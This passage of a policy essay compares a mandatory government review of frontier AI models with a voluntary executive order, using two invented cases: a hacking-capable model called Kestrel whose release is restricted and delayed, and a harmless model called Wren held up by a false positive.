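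Each of the three bills has something this procedure needs. SAFE has the testers, MONITOR has a clear rule that silence isn't permission, and the July FRONTIER text has the best protection against arbitrary orders. A bill that combined these features would probably still need the family approvals, the grounds for reopening and a narrow override.

### A dangerous model under both procedures

Suppose a company trains an invented model called Kestrel, which is unusually good at hacking. The company wants to start selling access on 1 June 2028 and will keep the weights to itself. If the full procedure were in force, events might go like this:

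- **3 January:** The company gives notice of the training run. CAISSI assigns testers and builds a realistic copy of a hospital network.
- **3 April:** Training ends. The company files its release plan and its own conclusion, which is that Kestrel cannot take over a well-defended hospital network. The first review begins.
- **17 April:** Kestrel crosses the classified threshold, and CAISSI opens a full review.
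- **25 May:** After weeks of improving the software that lets Kestrel act as an agent, testers get it to take over the network in three attempts out of ten.
- **1 June:** CAISSI issues its finding. Hospital software companies must have the model for 60 days before anyone else, and afterwards only verified security firms may use it to run programs against outside computers.
- **8 June:** The software companies get access and start fixing flaws.
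- **7 August:** CAISSI has tested the restricted version, and the company releases it to the public, 67 days late.

Under Executive Order 14409, the company doesn't have to tell anyone about the training run. Suppose it cooperates anyway and gives the government access for the full 30 days, from 10 April to 10 May. The testers had no warning, so they spend the first ten days building the network. By 10 May they know that Kestrel is a covered frontier model, but they haven't made it take over the hospital. Trusted partners get the model on 11 May and the public gets it on 1 June, without the restriction, even though everyone has followed the rules.

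The two cases diverge on 10 May, when the voluntary testers lose access and the others still have 22 days left. The difference in what they find depends on how hard the danger is to detect. Both groups would probably find it if that took five days, and neither would if it took six months.

If the voluntary testers happen to take over the network on 9 May, the company might well agree to a delay, as OpenAI did in 2026. But it might argue that the result was trivial, as Anthropic did, and the order has no procedure for settling that dispute. Officials could back down or send another export letter, which might cut off every customer at once. Under the full procedure, they would have conditions to choose from.

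The 67-day delay is worthwhile only if it protects somebody. Suppose a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model on 30 August. Hospitals whose suppliers fixed the flaws by 7 August would have 23 days to install the repairs. If the foreign model came out in mid-June instead, Kestrel's developer would have lost two months of sales for little benefit.

If a law with SAFE's 18-month wait took effect on 1 March 2027, most of its rules would not apply until September 2028, three months after Kestrel's planned release.

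### A harmless model that waits six weeks

The same procedure would sometimes hold back a model that was never dangerous. Imagine a small company with a model called Wren, which helps hospitals find mistakes in their software and adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. The company finishes Wren on 3 April and plans to release it on 20 April. On 17 April the first review wrongly flags it as dangerous.

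The company appeals on 20 April. On 4 May the judge reasonably leaves the hold in place, because a flagged model might have a 30% chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example of a hundred models. CAISSI finishes the full review on 1 June and clears Wren without conditions. Under the voluntary order, the company could have skipped the review and released Wren on time without causing any harm.

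Wren is 42 days late. If METR's trend still held, the best models' time horizon would have grown by about 30% in that time, so Wren would look more dated. The hospitals would have gone six weeks without a tool that could have made them safer, and a small company might struggle to pay its staff. Better officials wouldn't have prevented the loss, because nobody in this story behaved badly.

Such cases could easily outnumber those like Kestrel. In the hundred-model example, the test flagged 9.5 harmless models and four dangerous ones. If each of those harmless models were held up for 42 days, the needless delay would total about 400 days.

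A second, independent test at the start of the full review would greatly reduce this. If it took ten days and was as accurate as the first, it would clear nine out of ten of the harmless flagged models, and Wren could go on sale on 27 April, only a week late. But it would also clear one in five of the dangerous models that the first test caught. That may be acceptable for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. For a model whose weights the company plans to publish, CAISSI should finish the full review.
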